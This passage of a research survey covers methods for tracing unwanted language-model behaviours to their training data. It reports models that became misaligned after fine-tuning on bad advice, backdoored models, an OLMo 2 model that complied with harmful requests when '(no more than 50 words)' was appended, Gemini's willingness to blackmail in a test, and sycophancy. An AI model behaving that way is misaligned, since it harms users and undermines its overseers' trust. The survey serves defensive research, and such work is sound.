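The researchers also added harmless conversations in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. These resemble the unsafe conversations in subject and style, but they train the model to refuse rather than comply. WildGuard's score barely changed, at 0.817, while LESS fell to between 0.37 and 0.52. RepSim, which compares activations, fell from 0.989 to 0.585 on Llama-3.1-8B. Its earlier, near-perfect score had depended on the harmless data containing nothing similar to the unsafe requests.

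### Trait directions as queries

Kowal and colleagues compared different queries by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining Qwen2.5-7B. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful, with the harmful half consisting of extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to math problems. For ordinary influence functions, the query was the fine-tuned model's most malicious answer, as ranked by a judge, or an average over its five most malicious answers. Concept Influence used a trait direction for malice instead, and it reduced malice more reliably than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets.

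A trait direction can reduce matches on incidental details. In one query, the model gave violent advice about revenge, but its answer also mentioned identity verification and freedom-of-speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into components people can often interpret. Ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food. With the trait direction, the top groups were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

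The vector filter, which needs only activations, did well on medical advice and opinions. It failed on math mistakes, probably because a wrong sum contains no malicious language, so its activations lie no further along the malice direction than those of a correct sum. Methods that used gradients were more reliable on math mistakes.

These datasets are less informative about which harmful examples matter most. Training on only the top-ranked 10–20% of a mixture could make the model much more malicious than training on all of it. Kowal and colleagues report that, with insecure code, this raised the malice score from about 1 to about 10 out of 100. But half of each mixture was harmless, so a method that could only tell harmful examples from harmless ones would also have raised the score. Paulo and colleagues' main experiments avoid this problem because all of their examples were bad.

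Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, about 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of the English data raised its score on a test of conversational ability from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked as safest gave the same ability score and a malice score of 0.8.

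This is a good result for a method that takes so little compute, but malice fell by only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that reduction may come from training on less data, which leaves the model closer to its starting point. The ability score suggests that 5% of the data was enough to learn the conversational format, so the most informative comparison would be with a random 5%.

### Scores from a different model

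If influence scores carried over between models, developers could compute them once on a small model and reuse them for larger ones. Paulo and colleagues tested this with ten other models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, all of which became misaligned when trained on the same data. In each model, removing the examples its own scores ranked most influential left less misalignment than removing those ranked least influential.

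The harmful examples with the highest influence scores differed between models. When the same model was trained with different random seeds, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. When OLMo was retrained, scores from other models generally changed its misalignment in the right direction, but by less than its own scores did. Using scores from a model in the same family didn't reliably help. Scores from Qwen2.5-14B produced only half the gap in Qwen2.5-7B that Qwen2.5-7B's own scores did.

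*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) found much closer agreement between models of different sizes. Across language models trained on ten different data distributions, the losses of models with 57 million parameters were highly correlated with those of models with 760 million. In image classification, attribution scores from networks 1,000 times smaller predicted a large network's losses almost as well as its own scores did (an LDS of 0.19 compared with 0.21). But both LDS values are low, so the small networks matched only a weak predictor.

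The two findings are compatible. Khaddaj and colleagues trained small and large versions of the same kind of model on the same data. OLMo, Qwen and Llama had different training histories before they were trained on the bad advice, and those differences could affect what each model learned from it.

A query taken from one model can also fail in another. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gradients of insecure code resemble those of the misaligned answers that training on it causes on other subjects. In a Mistral model fine-tuned on insecure code, this similarity ranked insecure examples above closely matched secure ones with an AUROC of 0.865. In a Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.604. When the query was the Qwen model's harmful answers, Mistral's AUROC fell only slightly, to 0.832. But when the query was Mistral's answers, Qwen's fell to 0.247, which means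 the secure code usually ranked higher. The experiment involved no retraining, so it shows only how well gradient similarity distinguishes insecure code from secure code, not how much each example contributed to the misaligned answers.

### Behaviors that nobody has noticed

All of these scores require someone to know what to look for. In Paulo and colleagues' query, an answer's weight depends only on the judge's rating. Suppose fine-tuning also made the model slightly favor one company's products, and the judge ignored this. Two answers that differed only in the favoritism would get the same rating, and so the same weight. The query would pick up the favoritism only if it occurred more often in answers that the judge rated as worse for other reasons.

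The transfer between different kinds of question shows that the behavior doesn't have to match the query exactly. But that transfer worked because the same bad advice caused several kinds of misalignment, all of which the judge could recognize. There is no reason to expect the same transfer for an unrelated behavior.

Using a model's bad outputs as queries doesn't always work either. Jiao and colleagues normally used known unsafe examples as queries. When they used a small model's own unsafe answers instead, the gradient methods' detection scores fell to roughly those of random ranking on two of their three datasets. On one of these, LESS's score fell from 1.000 to 0.002. Paulo and colleagues' query may have worked better because it contrasts good and bad answers to the same question.

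Investigators may also be unable to pick out the harmful examples until a model is already misaligned. In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, the AUROCs before fine-tuning were 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen, both close to chance. The gradients connected insecure code to broader misalignment only in models that were already misaligned.

Kowal and colleagues tested a way to do attribution without specifying a behavior. They trained a very small language model to give malicious responses to a secret trigger, then looked for components of its activations that had appeared only after this training. Using these components as queries, they ranked the backdoored examples above the clean ones with an average precision of about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for random ranking. They didn't need to know the trigger or the malicious response, only to have the model from before the training and a set of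 data known to be clean.

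## Do these methods work on ordinary post-training data?

In most of the tests so far, researchers planted the harmful data themselves, so they knew there was a removable cause. Kowal and colleagues' OpenAssistant experiment was an exception, but its model had very little malice to remove. Developers who discover bad behavior in a new chatbot don't know whether it has a removable cause. Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, combines many datasets. The behavior may come from one dataset, from all of them, or from something the model learned earlier.

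Two 2026 studies looked for the sources of unintended behaviors in the OLMo models, whose developer, Ai2, publishes the whole training pipeline. One greatly reduced a harmful behavior by removing 8% of the data. The other examined seven behaviors, and for six of them, removing the highest-scoring examples generally worked no better than removing random ones.

The studies cover different stages of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) usually comes afterward and uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

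### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes the more successful attempt. After SFT, OLMo 2 7B refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". Adding a formatting instruction to other harmful requests had a similar effect, and the effect was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

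The researchers traced the habit by comparing two kinds of vector, both computed from the activations of the SFT model.

1. They had another model write 8,000 harmful requests and attached formatting instructions to them. They kept the 150 requests that produced harmful answers only from the DPO model and only with the instruction attached.
2. For each of these prompts, they ran the DPO model's answer and the SFT model's answer through the SFT model, averaged the activations at layer 20 over the tokens, and subtracted. The average of these differences is the behavior vector:

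$$b=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{x}\big[\bar a(x,y_{DPO})-\bar a(x,y_{SFT})\big]$$

3. For each training pair, they subtracted the average activation for the rejected answer from that for the accepted answer. The result is the datapoint vector:

$$d_i=\bar a(x_i,y_i^{+})-\bar a(x_i,y_i^{-})$$

4. They ranked all the training pairs by the cosine similarity between b and d_i.

The subtraction in the third step suits DPO well. At the start of DPO, a plain gradient step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction

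$$\nabla\log p(y^{+}\mid x)-\nabla\log p(y^{-}\mid x)$$

and the datapoint vector replaces each gradient with an activation. Projection difference makes a similar substitution for SFT, but it has to use the model's own answer as the baseline. In DPO the baseline is part of the training data.

Goodfire checked the behavior vector by adding it to the SFT model's activations. The model then complied with many more of the harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but hardly any more of those without one.

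The highest-ranked pairs mostly rewarded compliance with crude or explicit requests, which often included detailed instructions about tone and format. In one, the accepted answer was a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the rejected answer was a refusal. The lowest-ranked pairs rewarded refusal, including a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show. The dataset therefore trained the model both to comply and to refuse, and the ranking doesn't explain why the overall effect was more compliance.

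### Removing pairs, swapping answers and dropping sources

The researchers then changed the data, repeated DPO from the SFT model, and measured harmful answers to 120 requests from real chatbot users.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs out of 378,000 | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those 30,000 pairs | 78% |
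| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

When 30,000 pairs were removed or swapped, ranking them by the behavior vector worked better than ranking them with LESS, a gradient method adapted to DPO, or with a language model judge that rated how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. When only 3,000 pairs were removed, the smallest removal tested, both of the other methods did better than the behavior vector. Its advantage may therefore be that it finds many moderately relevant pairs, and someone willing to remove only a few might do better with a judge.

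Swapping answers probably worked better than removing pairs because it teaches the opposite lesson, while removal only omits the original one. Swapping also slightly reduced performance on grade-school math. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

The 84% isn't directly comparable with the other figures. The developers of OLMo 2 created the pairs by sampling answers from 20 language models. Goodfire identified the four models whose accepted answers appeared most often among the top 3,000 pairs, then removed every pair with an answer from any of them. If all 20 models contributed equally, that would remove about 37% of the data, more than four times the 30,000 pairs. The choice of models was also unstable, since each of four ranking methods picked a different set.

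Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the behavior vector, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes building the vector. Finding the 150 prompts required sampling 100 answers to each of the 8,000 requests, with and without the formatting instruction, from both models. This produced 3.2 million answers to rate, compared with 756,000 for the judge's ranking. At the same price per rating, building the vector would have cost about $2,100. A developer who already has clear examples of the habit could skip most of this work, but in this experiment the judge was probably the least expensive method overall.

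Later work suggests that the problem isn't peculiar to OLMo 2. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied the preference data for OLMo 3. DPO on this kind of data made four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters comply with more harmful requests than they had after SFT. Removing data helped, but the most consistent remedy was reward shaping, which adjusts the reward r for an answer by a score s that measures how strongly the answer expresses some concept:

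$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

A positive λ removes the incentive to learn the concept, and a negative one strengthens it. Reward shaping can therefore make a model safer than it was before DPO, whereas filtering can only stop it from becoming less safe.

### Seven behaviors in OLMo 3

Filtering SFT data would be valuable if it worked, because models already have many of their behaviors by the end of SFT. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports that each of two Gemini models had very similar safety test results after SFT alone and after full post-training.

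Rosser and Lee (2026) tried such filtering on a small scale. They began with OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT that covers 100 billion tokens, with an emphasis on math, code, instructions and reasoning. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the published SFT data. Then they selected seven behaviors that seemed to have increased:

- using bold text and other formatting
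- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- favoring the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

They scored every training example for each behavior in four ways. The first was EK-FAC, the approximation to influence functions that Grosse and colleagues used. The second was a probe trained to separate answers that strongly showed the behavior from answers that showed the opposite. The third was a language model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which rated each example. The fourth adapted Goodfire's approach to work on data without pairs. It measured how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on each training example and compared this with the average shift on prompts that elicited the behavior.

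For each method and behavior, Rosser and Lee removed the 10% or 25% of examples ranked highest, repeated the fine-tuning and compared the result with removing the same number at random. Refusal fell more than with random removal, especially when the judge or the probe ranked the examples, but the other behaviors generally did not. Removing progressively more of the examples that the judge had ranked highest for presenting both sides reduced that behavior no faster than random removal did.

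Removing 2,500 examples didn't reduce how often the model told users that their feelings were valid. This is especially odd because only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contained the word "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern".

Removing the examples that the probe ranked highest for ethical frameworks reduced that behavior, but this doesn't show that the filtering worked. The fine-tuning had largely failed, and the model resembled its starting point on all the other behaviors too. A filtered model can score low on a behavior just because it has become a worse assistant, so researchers need to measure both the behavior and the model's overall quality as an assistant.

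### The same methods on planted data

To check that their methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on this mixture caused emergent misalignment in 18.7% of answers. For each method, they then removed half the data based on its scores and trained again.

| Method used to remove 6,000 examples | Share of risky advice removed | Misaligned answers |
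|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Judge | 97% | 0% |
| Known source labels | 100% | 0% |

The judge and the probe worked on the planted data, so their failure on the seven behaviors needs an explanation. EK-FAC barely beat random removal even on the planted data, so its failure on ordinary data is less informative. It also removed slightly more risky advice than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. With 800 answers per condition, sampling error is too small to explain the gap in misalignment, but chance differences between training runs might.

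The control was much easier than the main task. Half of the data was harmful, and the researchers removed as many examples as there were harmful ones. All of the harmful data concerned finance, so a method could do well by recognizing the subject. Success on the control shows that the implementation works, but not that the same method could find 50 relevant examples among 25,000 varied ones.

### Behaviors that were already there

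One explanation for the failure is that fine-tuning didn't teach most of these behaviors. The model may already have learned what a typical AI assistant is like, including its habits, and fine-tuning may only have made it act that way more consistently. In that case, almost any assistant data would bring out these behaviors together, and there would be no small set of responsible examples to remove.

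The best evidence comes from Rosser and Lee's experiments with unrelated training data. They fine-tuned the same starting model only on coding problems, and separately only on reasoning and science problems. Political lean, presenting both sides and most of the other behaviors still appeared. Bold text and validating feelings were weaker, and refusal didn't increase. Refusal returned when they added to the coding data the examples that the judge or probe had ranked highest for refusal. This is good causal evidence that particular examples teach refusal, while many of the other behaviors can appear without examples about the relevant subject.

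They also tested whether the starting model would show the behaviors with a little help acting as an assistant. When they began its reasoning with "Okay", its scores moved toward those of the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviors the difference disappeared. In another test, they cut off answers from the published OLMo 3 model just before a behavior appeared, and the starting model usually continued with the same behavior. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, which SFT seems to have taught.

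Validating feelings is therefore a problem for this explanation, because filtering should have reduced the behavior if SFT taught it, and it didn't. Filtering worked better when training started from the pretrained model without mid-training, especially at removing this behavior with 10% of the data. This fits the idea that mid-training had already taught part of the habit, but the improvement was modest.

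Bold text seemed to offer a simpler test, because anyone can find it without an attribution method. Rosser and Lee deleted the double asterisks that mark bold in the training data, but the fine-tuned model used bold in just as many answers. A reader who attempted a quick replication with an AI model's help understood the original experiment to have changed only coding data. When the reader didn't limit the change to coding data, the model used bold less.

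The reader also couldn't reproduce the original increase in bold text, from 29% of answers to 96%. In the replication, the starting model already used bold in 69% of answers when its prompts were formatted as a chat. The replication may have used different questions from the original, and the reader warned that it could contain subtle errors. The high starting rate would support the idea that the habit was already present, but the successful removal would count against the claim that changing the data can't affect it. The bold-text result is still too uncertain to support either explanation.

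Bhalla and colleagues had more success with formatting in DPO. When they excluded the relevant tokens from training on preference data, a Llama model's use of bold text, tables and emojis returned to roughly its post-SFT level. They had less success with behaviors that were common before DPO. The model was already sycophantic after SFT, and even strong reward shaping left it about as sycophantic as before. They also removed preference examples of objectionable fan fiction, but DPO still increased the model's tendency to write it. The SFT data contained many more such stories, which supports the idea that DPO can amplify an existing behavior through related examples.

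### A cause spread over the whole dataset

A behavior might also be new but come from so many examples that removing a quarter of them makes no difference. Suppose a dataset provides 100 units of evidence for a habit, and any 20 are enough for the model to acquire it fully. If 250 examples supply 90 of the units, removing them leaves 10 and weakens the habit. But if the units are spread equally over 25,000 examples, removing any quarter of the examples leaves 75 units, which is still more than enough. In that case, even a perfect attribution method would do no better than random removal, because no example matters more than any other.

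The career advice data from Paulo and colleagues behaved partly like this, since training on 5% of the bad examples produced as much misalignment as training on all of them. In the OLMo 3 data, the examples might contribute through something as general as tone or an assumption about who is speaking. Phantom transfer, an earlier result in which a model still learned a trait after the removal of every example that seemed likely to teach it, may have a similar cause.

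Some unplanned habits, however, come from a small set of examples. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an assistant trained on about 940,000 public SFT examples. The model sometimes denied true statements about inventions, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data included about 250 examples that correctly rejected questions with false premises, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. The model had learned to reject questions of this form even when their premises were true.

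Murray and colleagues reduced the false denials by retraining the model either without the 250 examples or with added questions in the same form that had true premises. The model still rejected over 90% of false premises in every case. Leaving out the larger dataset that contained the 250 examples also lowered the general rate of denial, so even this fairly concentrated habit came partly from other examples.

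They traced other habits by comparing descriptions of the data. A language model writes ten short descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each answer, and an embedding model turns them into vectors. The method then finds the 1,000 answer descriptions closest to a strange feature of the model's output and counts which prompt features accompany them. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unnecessary code when a request used formal language. Of the 1,000 closest answer descriptions, 831 came from examples whose prompts used formal and elaborate vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses were in one coding dataset. That dataset is a plausible source, but the evidence for this habit is correlational.

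### Deleting examples and replacing them

Removing the examples that can produce a behavior may not prevent that behavior. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) shows this with two unwanted traits of Gemini: disbelief that the year is 2026, and willingness to commit blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

The researchers took 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data and collected answers to them from Gemini 3.1 Pro, keeping the original OLMo answers for comparison. The pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash acquired both traits when they fine-tuned it on the Gemini answers, but not when they fine-tuned it on the OLMo answers to the same prompts, so the answers were the main cause.

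They then looked for a subset of the data responsible for each behavior. For date confusion, they chose the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they chose 540 prompts where either answer involved role-play. The table gives the results for both subsets.

| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | OLMo | Present |
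| OLMo | Gemini | Absent |
| None, prompts removed | Gemini | Present |

The chosen examples are enough to produce the trait when everything else comes from OLMo, and replacing them prevents it. The trait survives if they are only removed, so a removal test alone would suggest that they don't matter. It probably survives because the model has no guidance on such prompts and generalizes from Gemini's remaining answers, whereas replacement gives it examples of different behavior in exactly the relevant situations.

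Google DeepMind concludes that attribution methods designed to predict the effect of removing a few examples work well for behaviors that depend on those examples, but poorly for behaviors that many different subsets of the data could produce. The blackmail result is less clear than the date result because nearly every change to the data affected blackmail, including changes to less than 1% of the answers. Replacement also requires another model that lacks the trait, and it may transfer that model's unwanted behaviors.

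The other experiments are consistent with replacement working better than removal. Goodfire reduced harmful compliance more by swapping answers than by removing pairs, and Murray and colleagues reduced false denials by adding counterexamples. Rosser and Lee mostly tested removal, so training on better answers to the same prompts might reduce some of the behaviors that persisted after removal.

### Were the scores good enough?

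Poor scores could also explain part of the failure. Rosser and Lee instructed the judge to ignore the topic of each training example and look for indirect signs such as deference, compliance and reluctance to disagree. They used the same instructions throughout, changing only the description of the behavior. The indirect signs have little to do with bold text, and a judge that ignores topic may overlook a conversation about someone's feelings. Removing the roughly 300 examples that contain the word "feeling" and retraining would be a simple check.

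The probe had the same weakness as the vector filter, because it scored the training answer without subtracting the score of the model's own answer. The activation method compared the model before and after fine-tuning, but it measured how the whole training run changed the way the model processed an example, so an example's activations may shift because of what the model learned from other examples.

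Better scores might therefore help with some behaviors, such as validating feelings. But they can't be a complete solution, because the coding-only model acquired several behaviors without being trained on any of the conversations that a better method would presumably have found.

### When filtering is likely to work

The two OLMo studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. The habit in OLMo 2 was failing to refuse, and refusal was the one behavior that Rosser and Lee could reliably reduce. Both studies therefore found that specific examples affect whether a model refuses harmful requests. Neither shows that filtering can remove a general feature of an assistant's style.

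| | OLMo 2 study | OLMo 3 study |
|---|---|---|
| Training stage | DPO | SFT |
| Data | 378,000 pairs of answers | About 25,000 single answers |
| Largest targeted removal | 8% of pairs | 25% of examples |
| Behavior before this stage | Rare | Often present when the model acted as an assistant |

The best-supported condition for these methods to work is that the training stage itself must teach the behavior. OLMo 2 rarely complied with the harmful requests before DPO, and OLMo 3 didn't learn refusal from coding data. By contrast, behaviors that appeared after training on coding data were hard to remove by filtering, and the sycophancy that Bhalla and colleagues found before DPO was hard to reduce with reward shaping. This condition isn't sufficient, because validating feelings seems to have been taught and was still hard to remove.

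These methods also work better when the cause of a behavior is concentrated in a small part of the data. The retraining experiments with Tülu 3 support this directly, and adding a selected set of refusal examples to OLMo 3's coding data restored refusal. But the studies don't establish how concentrated the cause has to be. In OLMo 2, removing 30,000 pairs still left 37% of the harmful answers.

Paired data may make attribution easier, but this is only a conjecture. A rejected answer provides a natural baseline, and the activation method did well with pairs and poorly without them. However, the two studies also used different behaviors, models and amounts of data. Researchers could test the conjecture by training the same starting model to show one behavior, once with pairs and once with only the accepted answers, and then filtering both datasets.

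Developers can check the better-supported condition before they score any data. They can give the earlier model the start of an assistant-style answer and see whether it already continues with the behavior, or fine-tune it on an unrelated part of the dataset and see whether the behavior appears. If it appears in either test, filtering out the most relevant examples probably won't remove it.

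## Can clustering reveal a behavior that nobody was looking for?

Almost every attribution method starts from a query, so somebody has to notice a behavior before they can trace it. Clustering might remove that requirement. A clustering algorithm groups nearby vectors without using labels, and a group that looks strange to a reader could become the query. Researchers first tried this on image classifiers, looking for unknown kinds of mistakes.

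### Hidden subclasses

A classifier can be accurate overall and still fail on a subgroup that its labels don't distinguish. One model for chest X-rays was much worse at recognizing a collapsed lung when the image showed no chest drain. Drains are the usual treatment, so the model did worst on the patients who still needed a diagnosis. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) looked for such subgroups in the classifier's activations.

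The last hidden layer is a good place to look for subgroups because a classifier's answer depends only on the activations there. If two subgroups of a class had the same distribution of activations, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the subgroups' activations are at least partly separate, and a larger gap implies more separation.

Their method trains a classifier on the ordinary labels, compresses the activations to a few coordinates, and clusters each class separately. It then trains a second classifier to do as well as possible on its worst cluster. Standard clustering algorithms often missed small groups, even well-separated ones. Simple arithmetic suggests one reason. The common algorithm k-means chooses clusters that minimize the average squared distance from each point to its cluster's mean. Splitting off a fraction ε of the data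 at a distance D from the rest lowers that average by

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$$

while splitting the data into equal halves a distance L apart lowers it by L²/4. If forty of a thousand medical answers are dangerous, they would have to be more than 2.5 times as far from the rest as one half of the subjects is from the other. Otherwise, an algorithm looking for two clusters will split the answers by subject. Sohoni and colleagues got around this by making more clusters than seemed necessary and discarding the spurious ones.

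The table shows how well the best-matching clusters captured groups on which the classifiers did badly. The middle two columns give minimum percentages, and the last column gives the share of training runs that met both.

| Group | Share of its class | Cluster members in the group | Group members in the cluster | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare digit "8" | 1.2% | 54% | 74% | 80% |
| Water birds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% | 100% |
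| Blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% | 100% |
| Blond men, using another model's embeddings | 6% | 93% | 68% | 100% |
| Benign skin lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 77% | 92% | 70% |

Training with the clusters raised accuracy on the worst group of birds from 63% to 76%. But a person would often have found the clusters hard to interpret, since as many as four in five images in the water-bird cluster didn't show a water bird on land.

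The skin lesions are the best example of discovery because the researchers weren't looking for that group. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.957 overall but only 0.875 on lesions that doctors couldn't diagnose without a biopsy. Someone who relied on the overall figure would have expected the classifier to miss fewer cancers among these lesions than it did.

### Domino

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automated the naming of groups as well. The method looks for "slices" (groups of examples that share some attribute) on which a classifier makes many errors.

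1. Convert each image to an embedding with a separate model, such as CLIP, whose training on captioned images gives a picture and its description nearby vectors.
2. Fit a mixture model, in which each slice S_j has its own typical embeddings, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. The fit maximizes

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

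where z_i is the embedding of image i, y_i its label and ŷ_i the classifier's prediction. If γ is 0, only the embeddings matter. A higher γ favors slices whose members share the same kind of error.

3. Average the embeddings in each slice and subtract the average for its most common class. Then search a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result.

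Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a known slice. The data included photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the slice in 36% of the combinations, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top-ranked phrase for the slice was the correct name or a synonym in 35–41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

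The classifier's own activations worked poorly for finding slices. On photographs, the share of correct images among a slice's top ten was nearly 15 percentage points higher with embeddings from outside models. The gap was much smaller when the classifier failed because it relied on a misleading feature, such as sky in a bird detector. A classifier's activations must represent any feature it uses, but they may not represent a distinction it never learned.

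*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) instead groups test examples that the training data influenced in similar ways. Each example gets a vector, built from its gradient and the curvature of the loss, such that the dot product of two vectors estimates the influence of one example on the other. As in other comparisons of gradients, the clusters depend on the model's errors as well as its activations. If two X-rays have almost the same activations, but the classifier misses a fracture in one and reports a nonexistent fracture in the other, they tend to fall in different clusters. Wang and colleagues describe the errors in a good cluster as "wrong for the same reason". Their method outperformed earlier ones on two benchmarks. It can also list the training examples that seem most responsible for a cluster's errors, though these lists are only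 as reliable as the influence estimates.

### How often are the groups real?

Finding one known slice is easier than finding everything wrong with a model. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to fail on one to three chosen kinds of image by mislabeling those images in the training data. Four discovery methods found between 43% and 88% of these blindspots on simple drawings of shapes, but between 9% and 48% on photographs, even with a looser definition of success. Domino found 64% on the drawings and 38% on the photographs.

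The methods found a smaller share of a model's blindspots when it had more of them, and most methods did worse on rarer blindspots. Many failures happened because a method merged several blindspots into one group. Plumb and colleagues also plotted several standard datasets in two dimensions and saw blindspots that earlier researchers had documented. But many of these were small or oddly shaped clusters that a standard algorithm would be unlikely to return.

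A cluster can also mislead because these methods tend to select errors. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of photographs that show zebras with people. If a method returns only the other 10%, the classifier will seem to fail on all such photographs.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people draw correct conclusions from the groups. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 images and asked them to describe where the model was failing. They then collected new images that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the whole class. 73% of descriptions based on Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% for a rival method and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically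 significant.

Descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice were no more likely to be correct than descriptions in general (60%, compared with 61% for all descriptions of slices from the two methods). Three students described each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices. This disagreement matters for attribution because an investigator would use their description of a cluster as the query, so two investigators could start from the same cluster and search the training data for different things.

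### From mistakes to habits

Slice discovery relies on labels to identify mistakes, but most chatbot answers have no single correct label. So researchers need some other sign that an answer is worth examining.

Murray and colleagues search for failures using a written description of a broad category, such as contradicting a user who is right. Their search tool, SURF, combines up to five prompt attributes, such as "mentions a scientific subject", and has a language model write prompts that fit them. A judge scores the answers from 0 to 100. Attributes common in high-scoring cases are more likely to be used in the next round. The researcher has to think of the category but not the particular habit. In one example of contradicting a correct user, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 5+8=13?" by saying that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13.

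When Murray and colleagues searched for unwarranted contradictions, 52% of the final prompts produced one from Haiku 4.5, compared with 9% for the larger Opus 4.5. SURF had selected these prompts to cause failures, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often ordinary users see such contradictions.

Once SURF has found a failure, its source can be suggested by matching text descriptions, the same method that traced Tülu 3's unnecessary code. Tülu 3 sometimes claims that other companies' models come from its own developer, Ai2. The likely source is a set of just 220 examples that teach the model who made it. In another case, one math dataset had mathematical typesetting code in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other math datasets, and 65% of its answers used a Python tool that Tülu 3 doesn't have. Adding the typesetting code to new math problems, without changing their meaning,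 made Tülu 3 use the missing tool 50% more often and lowered its accuracy. This shows that the typesetting affects the model's answers, but showing that this dataset taught the habit would require retraining the model without it.

### A matrix of prompts and training pairs

Goodfire's study of OLMo 2 also tried to find behaviors without describing any failure in advance. Instead of averaging behavior vectors over chosen prompts, Xiao and Aranguri took random prompts from real chatbot users and kept each prompt's vector b_x separate. They compared these with the datapoint vectors d_i of a random sample of training pairs:

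$$C_{xi}=\cos(b_x,d_i)$$

A high value means that DPO changed the model's answer in roughly the direction that the pair rewards. They then reordered the matrix by Ward's method, which starts with every row as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose combination adds the least variance. The same procedure orders the columns. An invented example shows the result:

| Prompt | Pair that rewards compliance | Pair that rewards refusal | Pair that rewards a long greeting |
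|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Harmful request 2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| "Hello" | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "Good morning" | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The two harmful requests have similar rows because DPO changed the model's answers to them in similar ways.

In the real matrix, two clusters contained harmful requests that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterward. The training pairs in one cluster rewarded compliance, while those in the other rewarded refusal, the opposite of what the model learned. Another cluster reflected formatting changes, and another longer greetings.

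This is promising because the harmful compliance appeared in a random sample. But the clusters mixed requests that had formatting instructions with harmful requests in general. Someone who saw them would learn that DPO had made the model more compliant, but might not realize that adding "no more than 50 words" could trigger the change. Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that the technique alone would have re-identified the behavior. They also knew about it before they examined the clusters, which makes a relevant cluster much easier to recognize.

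A random sample of prompts can easily miss a rare behavior. If one prompt in 1,000 elicits it, a sample of 500 has only a 39% chance of including at least one such prompt. The method also needs the model after DPO, so developers can't use it to find the behavior before training.

### Inspecting preference data before training

Bhalla and colleagues look for unexpected lessons in the preference data itself, using a sparse autoencoder, as Kowal and colleagues did to group fine-tuning data. The network learns a long list of directions d_k, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them:

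$$a\approx\sum_k f_k\,d_k$$

Most of the strengths f_k are zero for any given activation. Researchers interpret a feature by reading texts in which its strength is high.

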